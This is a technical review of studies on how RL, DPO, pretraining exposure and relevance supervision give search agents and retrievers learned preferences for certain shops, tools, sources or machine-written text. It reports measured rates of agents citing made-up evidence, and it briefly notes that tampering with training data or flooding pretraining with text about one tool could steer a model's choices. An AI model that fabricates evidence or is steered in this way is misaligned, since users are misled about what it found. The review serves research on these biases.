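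This method raised average accuracy on seven question sets by 7.3% over the best competing method for a 3-billion-parameter model (0.414 against 0.386) and by 5.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, made-up evidence fell from 16.1% of cases with Search-R1 to 4.1%. Most of that drop came from separating memory from retrieved text, since the rate was already 6.8% without the reward for matching. In this method, "source" means either memory or retrieved text, not a website, and all the retrieved text in training came from Wikipedia.

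However, one of the team's tests suggests that training can shift an agent's trust between memory and search. The team replaced the correct evidence for 5% of training examples with misleading text, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Search-R1's rate of made-up evidence rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, and its average accuracy fell from 0.415 to 0.376. According to the team, the misleading evidence taught the agent to rely too much on what it remembered.

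STAMP keeps the answer-only reward but adjusts the advantage assigned to each step. Each training question comes with hidden facts for the agent to find. A judge model checks which of the agent's cited pages support those facts, and the method credits the step that first brought up each supporting page. Each fact adds 0.03 to a step's advantage, up to a maximum of 0.10 per step. If one search brings up all the cited support for two facts, its advantage changes from +1 to +1.06 in a successful attempt, or from −1 to −0.94 in a failed one. STAMP's accuracy was higher than standard GRPO's by 2.0 points on BrowseComp, 5.5 points on a Chinese counterpart and 3.0 points on a third search benchmark, xbench-DS.

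This method rewards pages for being useful, whether or not their publishers are reliable. A page that copied a fact can get as much credit as the page that established it. The adjustment is also small, and steps without credit keep their full advantage, so site A in the earlier example would still gain most of its undeserved credit.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang and colleagues reward retrieval itself. They divide each question into subquestions and record which Wikipedia passages answer them. A search earns credit if it increases the share of subquestions for which the agent has found all the required passages, and the method compares this credit with that of other attempts at the same step. Applying this credit only to the query's words raised the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 51.25 to 54.34.

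Adding the same credit to the reward for the whole attempt gave a score of only 52.64, and shuffling the credit between attempts gave 52.22. Much of the gain therefore came from crediting the right search. The trained agent found more of the required evidence (32.0% on average, up from 27.5%) but did not consistently answer better with the same amount of evidence.

This reward also favours useful passages, and on the open web it could create a source preference directly. If annotators took every supporting passage from one encyclopedia, an agent would earn credit for finding a fact there but not elsewhere.

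Yang and colleagues combine a retrieval reward with a penalty for wrong answers. An agent earns 1 for a correct answer if it retrieved the passage the team designated as primary evidence, and less if it did not. It earns 0 for declining to answer an answerable question and −λ for a wrong answer. Once the agent has retrieved that passage, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is one third when λ is 0.5.

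GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can cancel this penalty. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, doubling λ doubles both the differences between rewards and σ, so the advantages stay the same. The team therefore left out the division. Eight false copies overturned 29% to 31% of their agents' otherwise correct answers, 30 to 44 percentage points less than for seven released RL-trained agents. The reward teaches agents to look beyond repetition, but someone has to decide beforehand which passage counts as primary.

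Other designs reward citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives an additional reward for well-supported reasoning, but only to attempts with correct answers. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 23.6% overall, slightly below the 24.1% for an answer-only reward. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, assigns 15% of the total reward to citations. Of that portion, 40% depends on whether the references match material the agent retrieved, and 60% on whether the cited sources support the claims. An agent could therefore earn this reward by accurately citing a false statement from an unreliable page.

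### Who sets the credibility ratings?

Some rewards do include the credibility of the source. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains a small model to decide which agents should handle a query. Part of the reward is a weighted average of the relevance and trustworthiness scores that another language model gives the retrieved content. Any source preference in the scoring model could pass into the trained model. For example, if the scorer overrates famous publishers, the trained model will get a higher reward for choosing agents that return their pages.

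*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses labelled examples to train models that score an agent's handling of evidence. The labels cover whether sources are independent, whether the agent identifies conflicts, and whether it resolves them by authority and recency. A reward for independence would help when three shops copy one product sheet, which a simple citation check would miss. Which sources count as authoritative still depends on the labellers' judgement.

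Fact-checking researchers often use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) warns that a system using these ratings inherits any bias in them, and notes that a single fixed rating doesn't reflect how an outlet's reliability varies by topic and over time. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, combined the site's ratings with rules based on domain endings and a manual list of about 150 domains.

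Su and colleagues found that RL can increase a model's reliance on trust ratings even when the ratings are not an explicit part of the reward. Their models read a fixed set of evidence and did not search. The team swapped the "high trust" and "low trust" labels without changing the evidence, and measured how often a confident verdict changed. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL training with GRPO raised this rate from 10.5% to 15.0%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the effect was small and inconsistent.

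Training may have made the larger model more willing to withhold judgement, with the labels then influencing when it did so. The increase in verdict switches came from switches to or from "not enough information", a verdict the model also gave more often overall (26% of the time, up from 16%). Switches between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. These results do not fit well with the model having learned to use the labels as a shortcut, which was possible because the correct verdict in the training data was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source.

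The team also tried to teach the smaller model to use the labels appropriately by giving it a higher reward when its confidence and requests for more evidence matched the sources' ratings. This did not reduce the number of changed verdicts. Training the model on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped but with the same correct verdict both times, lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8%. It had no detectable effect on the larger model.

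## Experiments that train a source preference into a model

A model can learn to prefer a shop even when training rewards it only for picking the better product. Song and colleagues showed this with invented shops, in the most direct test so far of the shortcut described in the previous section. Other teams have shifted a model's choices by having it read about one tool, or have compared models with different post-training. These experiments show that training can create, remove and reverse a preference. They are less informative about search agents because most involve no searching.

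### A preference for an invented shop

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Each training example gave the model a shopping request and two real products to choose between. The team replaced the products' web addresses and shop names with invented names, such as Kelto and Varnis, so the models had no earlier knowledge of the shops.

In every pair, one product met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. For example, if the user wanted a grey, machine-washable rug, both rugs might be grey but only one washable. DPO raised the probability of choosing the better product, and the shop names did not affect which product counted as better.

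The team varied only how often the better product carried a target shop's name, setting the share at 50%, 80% or 20% of the 5,000 training pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the target shop gained no advantage from its position.

The test used 1,000 product pairs from requests outside the training set. Both products in each pair met the same requirements. The team showed each pair four times, once for each combination of product order and shop-name assignment. A model that ignored the names would therefore choose the target shop exactly half the time, even if it strongly preferred one of the products.

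The table gives the results, along with those of a second experiment with Amazon as the target. The ranges cover the three models and, for Amazon, three rival shops.

| Target shop | Chosen before training | After training with target on 50% of better products | After 80% | After 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | About 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 70.1–75.1% | 24.5–28.5% |
| Amazon | 53.7–62.7% | 49.7–51.9% | 78.0–82.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

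Training with balanced names created no preference, so the preference must come from the link between the target shop and product quality. The models favoured the shop when training linked it to better products and avoided it when training linked it to worse ones.

A rate of 75% means that the name had a large influence. Suppose the name determines the choice in some pairs, and the product descriptions or their order determine it in the rest. The model then chooses the target shop every time in the first group and half the time in the second. The name would have to determine the choice in half of all pairs to produce an overall rate of 75%, and in 40% of them to produce a rate of 70%.

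The results are slightly below the rough 80% benchmark from the previous section, and far below the near-total preference that DPO could produce when the model had only the name to choose by. The descriptions probably still affected many choices, but training may also have stopped before the preference reached full strength.

A shop's record is a reasonable guide when the model cannot tell which of two rugs is better. The preference becomes harmful if the shop's record changes after training, or if the model gives the shop's name more weight than a visible difference between products. The test used only equally good products, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would pass over a better one, as finished models did in live searches.

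The task was also much simpler than search. The models wrote no queries, and the training responses contained only the choice, with no reasoning. In the test, the team compared the probabilities of the two choices instead of letting the model write an answer. An agent that reasons through each requirement first might rely less on the name. It might also use the name in its reasoning, as the agent in the earlier example did when it cited "typical Walmart pricing".

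### Removing or reversing a preference for Amazon

All three models started with a mild preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. Balanced training brought the rate at which they chose Amazon close to 50% in all nine combinations of model and rival. The preference strengthened when Amazon was the source of 80% of the better products in training, and reversed when it was the source of 20%. In the largest reversal, Tulu-3-8B-SFT went from choosing Amazon over Etsy 62.7% of the time to 17.7%.

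Tulu-3-8B-SFT started out choosing Amazon 58% to 63% of the time. This checkpoint comes from before the DPO and RL stages of its developers' recipe, so it must have acquired the preference during pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

The same training generally had a larger effect with real shops than with invented ones, in both directions. The models' initial preference for Amazon can't explain this, because it should have made the reversal smaller. Perhaps a model learns a new tendency more easily for a name it already represents well, but the team did not test this.

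Balancing the training data is an appealing remedy because the better product still wins every training pair, so the developer's standard of quality doesn't change. The simplest method is to relabel products, as in these experiments. Keeping the true labels would mean discarding data. If Amazon had the better product in 4,000 of 5,000 pairs, a balanced set could include only 1,000 of those 4,000 along with the other 1,000, and the developer would lose 60% of the data.

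Both methods require the developer to know which sources to balance. That is easy with two shops, but a search agent may encounter thousands of sites, many of them only a few times. Balancing also discards any useful information in a source's record, which might be acceptable for shops but less so for medical advice. And because training data can evidently create a preference, someone who tampered with that data could make the model favour a particular source.

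### Reading about one tool

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would favour a provider just from reading a lot about it. It studied online tools instead of websites. The benchmark has ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as detecting the language of a text, and 100 requests for each group. The model has to choose between interchangeable providers, as it does when search results are equally good.

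The team picked one language-detection tool and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 3.5 million tokens of text about it, including blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists. Each document was about 1,200 words long and repeatedly mentioned the tool's name and description. The team then continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on this text. This trained the model only to predict the text, with no reward and no examples of an agent choosing a tool.

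Before this training, Qwen3-8B chose the tool 0.6% of the time. It chose the tool 12.2% of the time after training on a third of the text and 12.8% after training on all of it, so further repetition added very little.

The extra reading raised the tool's share more than twentyfold from almost nothing, but the share stayed below the 20% that each of the five tools would have if the model chose evenly. Blankenstein and colleagues likewise conclude that exposure explains only part of the bias they found. They trained one model on text about one tool and compared it with the same model before that training. Training another copy on text about a rival tool would help to separate the effect of the tool's name from the effect of reading about language detection in general.

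An earlier experiment suggests that exposure can also change how much a model learns from a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a model on statements tagged as coming from one of two sources, one reliable and one unreliable. The tags didn't indicate which source was reliable, but the model could infer it because that source's statements were more useful for predicting other training examples. In a second round of fine-tuning on new statements, the model learned more from the source that had been reliable. The differences were small but statistically significant.

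The experiment shows that a model can learn a source's reliability from ordinary text prediction and apply it to new statements. This trust changed what the model stored in its weights. The experiment did not involve choosing between search results, so this is a different kind of trust from the kind a search agent shows when it weighs two pages. A preference learned this way could be sensible as long as the source stays reliable.

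### Letting chance decide

Blankenstein and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A separate model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists the tools that can handle it, and software then picks one at random. The main model receives only that tool and uses it to complete the task.

The team measures bias as the share of choices that would have to change for the model to use every tool equally often. For example, a model that uses one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores 0.4, because 40% of its choices would have to change. For GPT-4.1 mini, the remedy reduced the average bias between tools from 0.338 to 0.108 and the bias towards certain positions in the list from 0.422 to 0.079.

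The remedy depends on how well the filter identifies suitable tools. In a test with eight candidate tools per request, 99.6% of the tools listed by the filter, Qwen3-14B, were suitable, so choosing randomly from its list rarely produced an unsuitable one. But the filter found only 89% of the suitable tools, and it returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. If the filter regularly leaves out the same provider, its bias replaces the main model's.

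A shopping or hotel agent could use the same method, filtering results by the user's requirements and then picking at random from those that remain. The method works less well when the agent must decide whom to believe. In the vacuum cleaner example, the magazine was six times as likely as the manufacturer to be the one that was right, and picking a noise figure at random would ignore that difference. Random choice suits sources that are interchangeable, and it leaves the model's preference in place for any task done without the filter.

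### Two models from one Llama base

The experiments above set out to change a source preference, but ordinary post-training can also change one as a side effect. For example, Khan and colleagues found a difference in source preference between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces.

The researchers contrast this with work by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, who varied the instruction-tuning datasets and concluded that most cognitive biases in language models form largely during pretraining. A later study by the same group found that post-training can strengthen some of these biases. The two positions are compatible, because pretraining could give a model its knowledge of sources' reputations and post-training could determine how strongly that knowledge affects its choices.

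The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference. The DeepSeek model may have picked up R1's preferences from the traces, but Khan and colleagues did not test R1 itself. It may also have learned to reason at length, which could change its choices even if it evaluated the sources the same way. Post-training does not always have such a visible effect, since Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have similar preferences.

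### Training a model to discount copies

As described earlier, models stopped favoring a government record when a conflicting social media record appeared twice. *Whose Facts Win?* reports an attempt to remove this effect of repetition while keeping a model's ranking of sources. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer as though each record appeared only once.

They used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy as the student. The teacher saw two conflicting records without any repetition. The student saw that same prompt and another in which one record appeared twice, and training pushed its answers on both towards the teacher's answers on the plain prompt. The loss was:

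L = 0.2 × KL(teacher on plain ‖ student on plain) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on plain ‖ student on repeated)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's date a 65% chance of being chosen. The first term penalises the student for drifting from the teacher when nothing is repeated. The second term penalises it if its probability for that date drops below 65% because the rival date appears twice. The researchers then trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to help preserve the original preferences.

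The 1,500 training pairs attributed records only to newspapers and named individuals. The test used different fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed records to government bodies and social media users instead. It also prompted the model to consider the sources' credibility. The results are averages over seven training runs.

When a government record conflicted with a record that had no source, repetition originally shifted the model's answers by 45.9 percentage points. After training, with the added prompt, the shift was 9.6 points, a 79% reduction. The model's preference for the government record, measured without repetition, fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, about 73% of its original size. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell by 78%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

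The change therefore carried over to unfamiliar types of source. This is encouraging but perhaps not surprising, because a duplicate looks the same whoever published it, so the model could learn to discount copies without learning anything about newspapers or individuals. The experiment does not show that a preference for one newspaper would spread to others.

The method also strengthened Gemma-3-4B's preference for government sources over social media, although the researchers had tried to keep such preferences constant. The gap was 3.4 points originally and 9.1 points after training, with the added prompt. The prompt may explain much of the increase, since it draws attention to credibility, but the published comparison changes the prompt and the weights together, so it can't separate their effects.

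Gemma-3-4B is a small model. The researchers also acknowledge that deleting duplicates would work just as well in such a simple setting. On the web, three shops may reword the same product sheet, so a model would first have to recognise that their pages share an origin.

### A research agent that keeps to its old tools

In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba that had already been through full search training. It had learned to use web search, a page browser, a search engine for scholarly papers, a Python interpreter and a file reader. The team added three image tools and tested the agent on 100 questions from VDR-Bench, a benchmark that requires visual search.

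On average, the trained agent called its original tools 34.8 times per question and the new ones 3.0 times, so the new tools received 8% of its calls. The share was 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size (8.4 calls to the original tools and 5.1 to the new ones), and 26% for Gemini-2.5-Pro (14.0 and 5.0). Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia, the agent's tendency to fall back on the tools and routines it knows.

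These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because Tongyi DeepResearch searches the web so much more than the other models. It used the tool that describes an image about as often as Gemini did (1.84 times per question against 1.88), but it made less use of the tools for locating objects and for searching with part of an image. It never used the scholarly search engine on these questions, although it had trained with it, so its preference seems to be for searching and browsing the web rather than for every tool from its training.

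To see whether the agent could do better, the team took 100 of its failed attempts at visual questions. In each, a teacher model picked a turn where a different decision might have helped and proposed a new thought and action. The agent then continued on its own. It succeeded in 23% of cases with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the teacher and 17% with GPT-5, compared with 11% when it continued from its original decision. On 100 failed text searches, the rates were 9% and 6%, compared with 4%.

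So some failures came from habit rather than a lack of ability, at least on the visual questions. On the text questions, the agent had only two more successes with GPT-5. The teacher also supplied some reasoning, which may have helped the agent in ways unrelated to its choice of tool. As a remedy, the team collects the suggestions that lead the agent to a correct answer, fine-tunes it on them and then resumes RL.

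The comparison with Qwen can't prove that search training caused the inertia, because the two models differ in more than that training. Choosing a tool is also different from choosing a website, although it can limit which sites an agent sees. An agent that never opens its scholarly search engine will find fewer papers, regardless of any preference for or against journals.

The table compares how closely the main experiments approach the case of a search agent with a learned preference for certain sites.

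| Experiment | What the training used | Parameters | How far the test moved from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Choices between two products | 8–9 billion | New requests, but the same shops and the same kind of choice |
| Blankenstein and colleagues | Text about one tool | 8 billion | From predicting text to choosing a tool |
| Khan and colleagues | General post-training | 8 billion | From general tasks to choosing news, papers and products |
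| *Whose Facts Win?* | Answers to conflicting records | 4 billion | New types of source, but the same question format |
| Liu and colleagues | Full search tasks | 30 billion | From mainly text-based tasks to visual questions with new tools |

The experiments with the strongest evidence about cause are the least like real search. Song and colleagues changed one feature of the training data and kept everything else fixed, but their models only chose between pairs. Liu and colleagues tested a working research agent. The models they compared it with differed from it in many ways, so it is harder to tell what caused any difference in results.

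### Full search training and the choice of websites

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on whole search trajectories and then measured which domains it favours when the content is equally good. Several teams have recorded how agents' behaviour changes during search training, but they mostly count tool calls and opened pages.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides the clearest of these results. It compared RL using a live search engine with RL using a simulated one. The simulated engine left details out of the extracts in its result lists by design, so an agent had to open pages to answer fully. Both kinds of training reduced searches from about 5 per task to 3.5. But requests to read a full page rose from 2.5 to 4.0 with the simulated engine and fell to 1.5 with the live one. The live extracts often contained enough information, and the agent learned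 to skip the pages.

Both agents were learning to answer the same kind of question, but they developed opposite reading habits because their environments rewarded different behaviour. An environment could plausibly teach a preference for certain sites in the same way, for example if one site's pages always loaded and another's often failed, though the experiment didn't test this. An agent that stops opening pages will also depend more on what a site or search engine puts in the extract, which could indirectly favour some sites.

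Other training runs have changed what agents consult. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), the untrained model made 38.6 searches per task and opened only 0.29 pages per search. SFT nearly halved the searches and substantially increased the page visits. *MTA-Agent* (2026) reports that RL raised an agent's use of web search from 72% to 99% and its use of reverse image search from 55% to 79%. In *ProMSA* (2026), by contrast, an agent relied heavily on text search before RL and shifted away from it afterwards. The effect of search training on tool choice therefore varies, probably with the questions and the cost of each call.

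The label swap that Su and colleagues tried on fact-checking models is still the nearest experiment on source labels and RL. When "high trust" labels were changed to "low trust", the confidence of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell by 7.3 percentage points, and the model asked for more searching 6.7 points more often. This response was appropriate because the prompt told models to use the labels this way. If a real search agent responded similarly, it would search further after finding a distrusted source and could stop early after finding a trusted one. A source preference could then affect how thoroughly the agent checks a claim as well as which site it believes.

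*DR Tulu* (2025) comes closest to measuring which domains appear in an agent's search results after full search training. The researchers listed the most common domains in the web search results of a checkpoint from partway through RL, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On health questions, these included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and a government library of biomedical papers, and on general research questions, they included ResearchGate, the OECD and GitHub. The researchers interpret this as the agent adapting its searches to the task.

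That may be right, but the lists show what the search engine returned, not which pages the agent opened or believed. A health question is likely to bring up health sites whoever writes the query. The analysis also covers only one checkpoint, so it can't show whether RL made these domains more or less common in the results.

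## What the training of ranking models shows about learned source bias

Retrievers, the models that rank documents for a query, are a better-studied parallel to search agents. Developers have released several retrievers at more than one stage of training, so researchers can measure a preference before and after training on labelled search data. The best-studied preference is source bias, a tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, or the reverse. In this research, "source" means whether a person or a language model wrote the text, not which site published it.

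Most of the studies use dense retrievers, which turn the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and score the passage by the dot product of the two vectors. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model such as BERT. Many then train it on unlabelled text, for example by treating neighbouring sentences as a match. The last stage, relevance supervision, uses queries for which people have marked a relevant passage. Training raises the score of the marked passage, called the positive, relative to other passages, called negatives. The usual dataset is MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages.

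### Machine-written text ranks higher

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact (5,183 abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (109,739 texts from Wikipedia). They then ran each collection's test queries on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. Human judges compared 50 pairs of originals and rewrites from each collection, and rated the two versions equally relevant in all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

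The team scored each ranking twice, first counting only the human-written relevant passages as correct and then only the machine-written ones. The score, NDCG, is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top. NDCG@1 considers only the first result, so here it is the percentage of queries for which a relevant passage of the given kind came first. Relative Delta compares the two scores:

Relative Δ = (human − machine) / (½ × (human + machine)) × 100%

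On SciFact, the retriever Contriever scored 24.0 for human-written passages and 31.0 for machine-written ones. The Relative Delta is the difference (−7.0) divided by the mean (27.5), or −25.5%. Negative values mean machine-written text ranked higher.

All four dense retrievers in the study favoured machine-written text on both collections. TF-IDF and BM25, two older methods that match words, favoured the human originals. Many search systems also use a second model to reorder the first results, which could make the bias worse. On SciFact, BM25 alone had a Relative Delta of +23.9, but this fell to −67.3 after the monoT5 model reordered its results (positive values favour human text and negative values favour machine-written text).

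Relative Delta can exaggerate the bias of a poor retriever because it divides by the mean score, which is small. Scores of 3.0 and 6.7 give about −76%, although the gap between them is only about half of Contriever's.

### The same retrievers before and after training

Those four dense retrievers were all trained on MS MARCO, so the results couldn't show whether the bias came from the type of model or from that training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compares four retrievers that had learned only from unlabelled text with versions trained on MS MARCO, on the human-written passages of each test collection, or on the machine-written versions of the same passages. The table gives Relative Delta at NDCG@1.

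| Retriever | Test collection | Before relevance training | After MS MARCO | After the collection's human-written text | After its machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
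| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before relevance training, the retrievers favoured human-written text in four of the eight cases and machine-written text in the other four. After training on MS MARCO, they favoured machine-written text in seven. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards machine-written text, but three of the eight figures moved towards human-written text. E5, for example, already had an extreme preference for machine-written text on SciFact, and training reduced it.

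Some of the retrievers also became less accurate after training. E5 ranked a relevant passage of either kind first for 53% of NQ320K queries before MS MARCO training, but for only 25% afterwards. One AugTriever model fell from 46% to 10% on SciFact. Contriever is the most convincing case because its preference reversed on both collections while its accuracy improved, from 50% to 55% on SciFact and from 43% to 58% on NQ320K. The researchers used a publicly released MS MARCO version of Contriever instead of training their own.

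Training on a test collection's own human-written text had inconsistent effects. On NQ320K, all four retrievers ended up strongly favouring human-written text, while on SciFact three of the four slightly favoured machine-written text. But in all eight cases, training on the machine-written versions left the retriever more favourable to machine-written text than training on the human-written versions did. The queries and the meaning of the passages were the same, so the difference must come from how the passages were written.

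### How relevance labels could teach a style

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They calculated the human-written and machine-written shares of the top five results, giving higher places more weight, and subtracted the machine-written share from the human-written share. The score runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. Unlike Relative Delta, it counts irrelevant results as well as relevant ones.

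Five of the 13 retrievers had gone through heavy relevance supervision, and they favoured machine-written rewrites over the originals in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. The other eight, which were general-purpose or unsupervised models, had mixed preferences. The rewrites tended to be shorter than the originals, which could have given them an advantage. In a repeat test with longer rewrites, the five heavily supervised retrievers still favoured the rewrites in 64 of the 70 combinations, though usually by less.

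The team then trained three of the unsupervised models on MS MARCO. Training shifted preference towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 combinations. In the other eight, the model already favoured machine-written text, and training weakened that preference. Together with the E5 result on SciFact, this suggests that MS MARCO training moves retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine-written text, whether they start below or above that level.

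The proposed explanation is that passages marked relevant in the training data also differ from the rest in style. Annotators tend to mark clear, well-edited passages as answers, while the negative examples come from a more varied pool. Huang and colleagues compared passages on perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text, and inverse document frequency, which is high when a passage uses rare, specific words. Passages marked relevant in MS MARCO had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written rewrites differed from their human originals in the same two ways.

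A retriever can learn such a difference because of how contrastive training works. For an unlimited model with unlimited data, the ideal score for a passage d and query q is:

s(q, d) = log[p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q)] + C(q)

Here p_pos and p_neg are the probabilities of drawing the passage as a positive and as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every passage. Suppose that, among passages with equivalent content, 60% of positives are fluent but only 40% of negatives are. Fluency then adds ln(0.6/0.4) (about 0.41) to the ideal score, and clumsiness subtracts the same amount. Rewriting a clumsy passage fluently would therefore raise its score by 0.81 without making it more relevant. The same kind of shortcut might lead an agent to favour a site.

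To test the explanation, the team trained BERT retrievers that differed only in their negatives. One used as negatives the passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, so positives and negatives had similar styles. Its average preference was −0.023. The average was −0.097 when the team added one negative mined from the wider collection for each query, and −0.109 when it used only mined negatives.

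Mined negatives are also harder to tell apart from the right answer, which could have caused the difference. To test this, the team used BM25 to mine difficult negatives from passages marked as relevant to other queries. The average preference was again −0.023, so the pool the negatives came from seems to matter more than their difficulty.

Choosing negatives from that pool is one of the team's two remedies. It costs some accuracy: average NDCG@5 was 0.478 with the mined version, compared with 0.493 for the standard mix. The other remedy needs no retraining. The team averages the difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written versions of the same passages, scales this average to a unit vector n, and removes that component from every passage vector v:

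v′ = v − (v · n)n

The team estimated n from 1,100 pairs outside the dataset being tested. The correction left 13% to 68% of the original bias, depending on the retriever. The team didn't report whether it made the rankings less accurate.

Two results don't fit the explanation well. Huang and colleagues found that a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ320K, favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, while all four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human-written text after training on NQ320K. Different negatives might explain why Huang and colleagues' retriever learned to favour machine-written text and Xion and Nejdl's didn't, but not why Xion and Nejdl's so strongly favoured human-written text. Those four had trained on text from the collection used to test them, so they may have become familiar with its wording.

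This explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect of machine-written training text. Xion and Nejdl mention no mined negatives. If they used only the other passages in each batch as negatives, their positives and negatives were equally machine-written, and the style could not have helped to separate them. Yet the retrievers still shifted towards that style. Training on a style may be enough to create some preference for it, even when the style doesn't help predict the labels.

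### The dispute over perplexity

An earlier explanation is that the bias comes from pretraining. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrievers inherit a preference for predictable text from the language models they are built on. Machine-written text is usually more predictable, so it ranks higher.

Their most direct evidence comes from rewriting the same documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At lower temperatures, the rewrites had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable to a language model, and a retriever called ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. All the rewrites were machine-written, so authorship alone can't explain the trend. But temperature also affects word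 choice, so other features of the text may have changed too.

The team also used two-stage regression to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The first stage predicts each document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second uses that prediction to explain the relevance score. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and statistically significant in ten. On SCIDOCS, a dataset of scientific papers, it was significant for only one of six retrievers.

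This regression is weaker evidence than it appears. Authorship has only two values, so the method in effect divides the average difference in score between machine-written and human-written text by the average difference in perplexity. It assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine-written text also ranks higher because it is shorter or more specific, the estimated effect of perplexity will include that advantage.

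Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. BERT-style pretraining teaches a model to fill in hidden words. They argue that, under certain assumptions, changing a document's vectors to make its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that retrieval training preserves the connection between the vectors and the part of the model that predicts words. This is a strong assumption, because relevance training greatly changed the same model's preferences in the later experiments.

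Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever to measure how predictable each version of a passage was, then checked whether the more predictable version also received the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs or fewer. The rate was 46.1% on SciFact for Contriever after MS MARCO training, which favoured machine-written text on that dataset.

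The test has its own weakness, because BERT's prediction layer may not work properly on a model that has changed since pretraining. When Wang and colleagues used the same technique to compare retrievers, those that predicted words better generally ranked documents better, but Contriever was an exception.

Each side's correction also provides some evidence. Wang and colleagues subtract the estimated effect of perplexity from every relevance score. This moved the Relative Delta of a retriever called TAS-B from −49.2 to −10.0 on a set of web queries, but it moved that of a BERT retriever from −2.9 to +29.2 on SCIDOCS. Perplexity evidently doesn't have one fixed effect that a developer can subtract everywhere. Huang and colleagues compared a version of this correction with their own, and found that 64.5% of the original bias remained after the former and 51.2% after the latter.

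The two explanations overlap, because labelled data could teach a retriever to reward low perplexity among other features, but they differ on where the preference comes from. The checkpoint comparisons suggest that it comes from relevance training, since a preference inherited from pretraining should have appeared consistently before that training as well as after it. Perplexity is probably only a small part of what the retrievers learn, as its correlation with relevance scores was between −0.021 and −0.033 across 57.6 million query-document pairs. A small effect can still decide the order of two passages with the same meaning, which is what these experiments compare.

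### What a biased retriever does to an agent's training

An agent can learn only from the passages it sees. Suppose a human-written page and a machine-written copy compete for the last place in the results. If the retriever always ranks the copy higher, the agent never sees the original, so RL has no attempts in which the agent used it.

Agents trained on 2018 and 2019 copies of Wikipedia are very unlikely to have learned a preference for machine-written text this way, because those copies predate its spread. Their retrievers could still have favoured some human writing styles over others. The same retrievers could have a larger effect on the open web, where they would rank human-written text against machine-written text.

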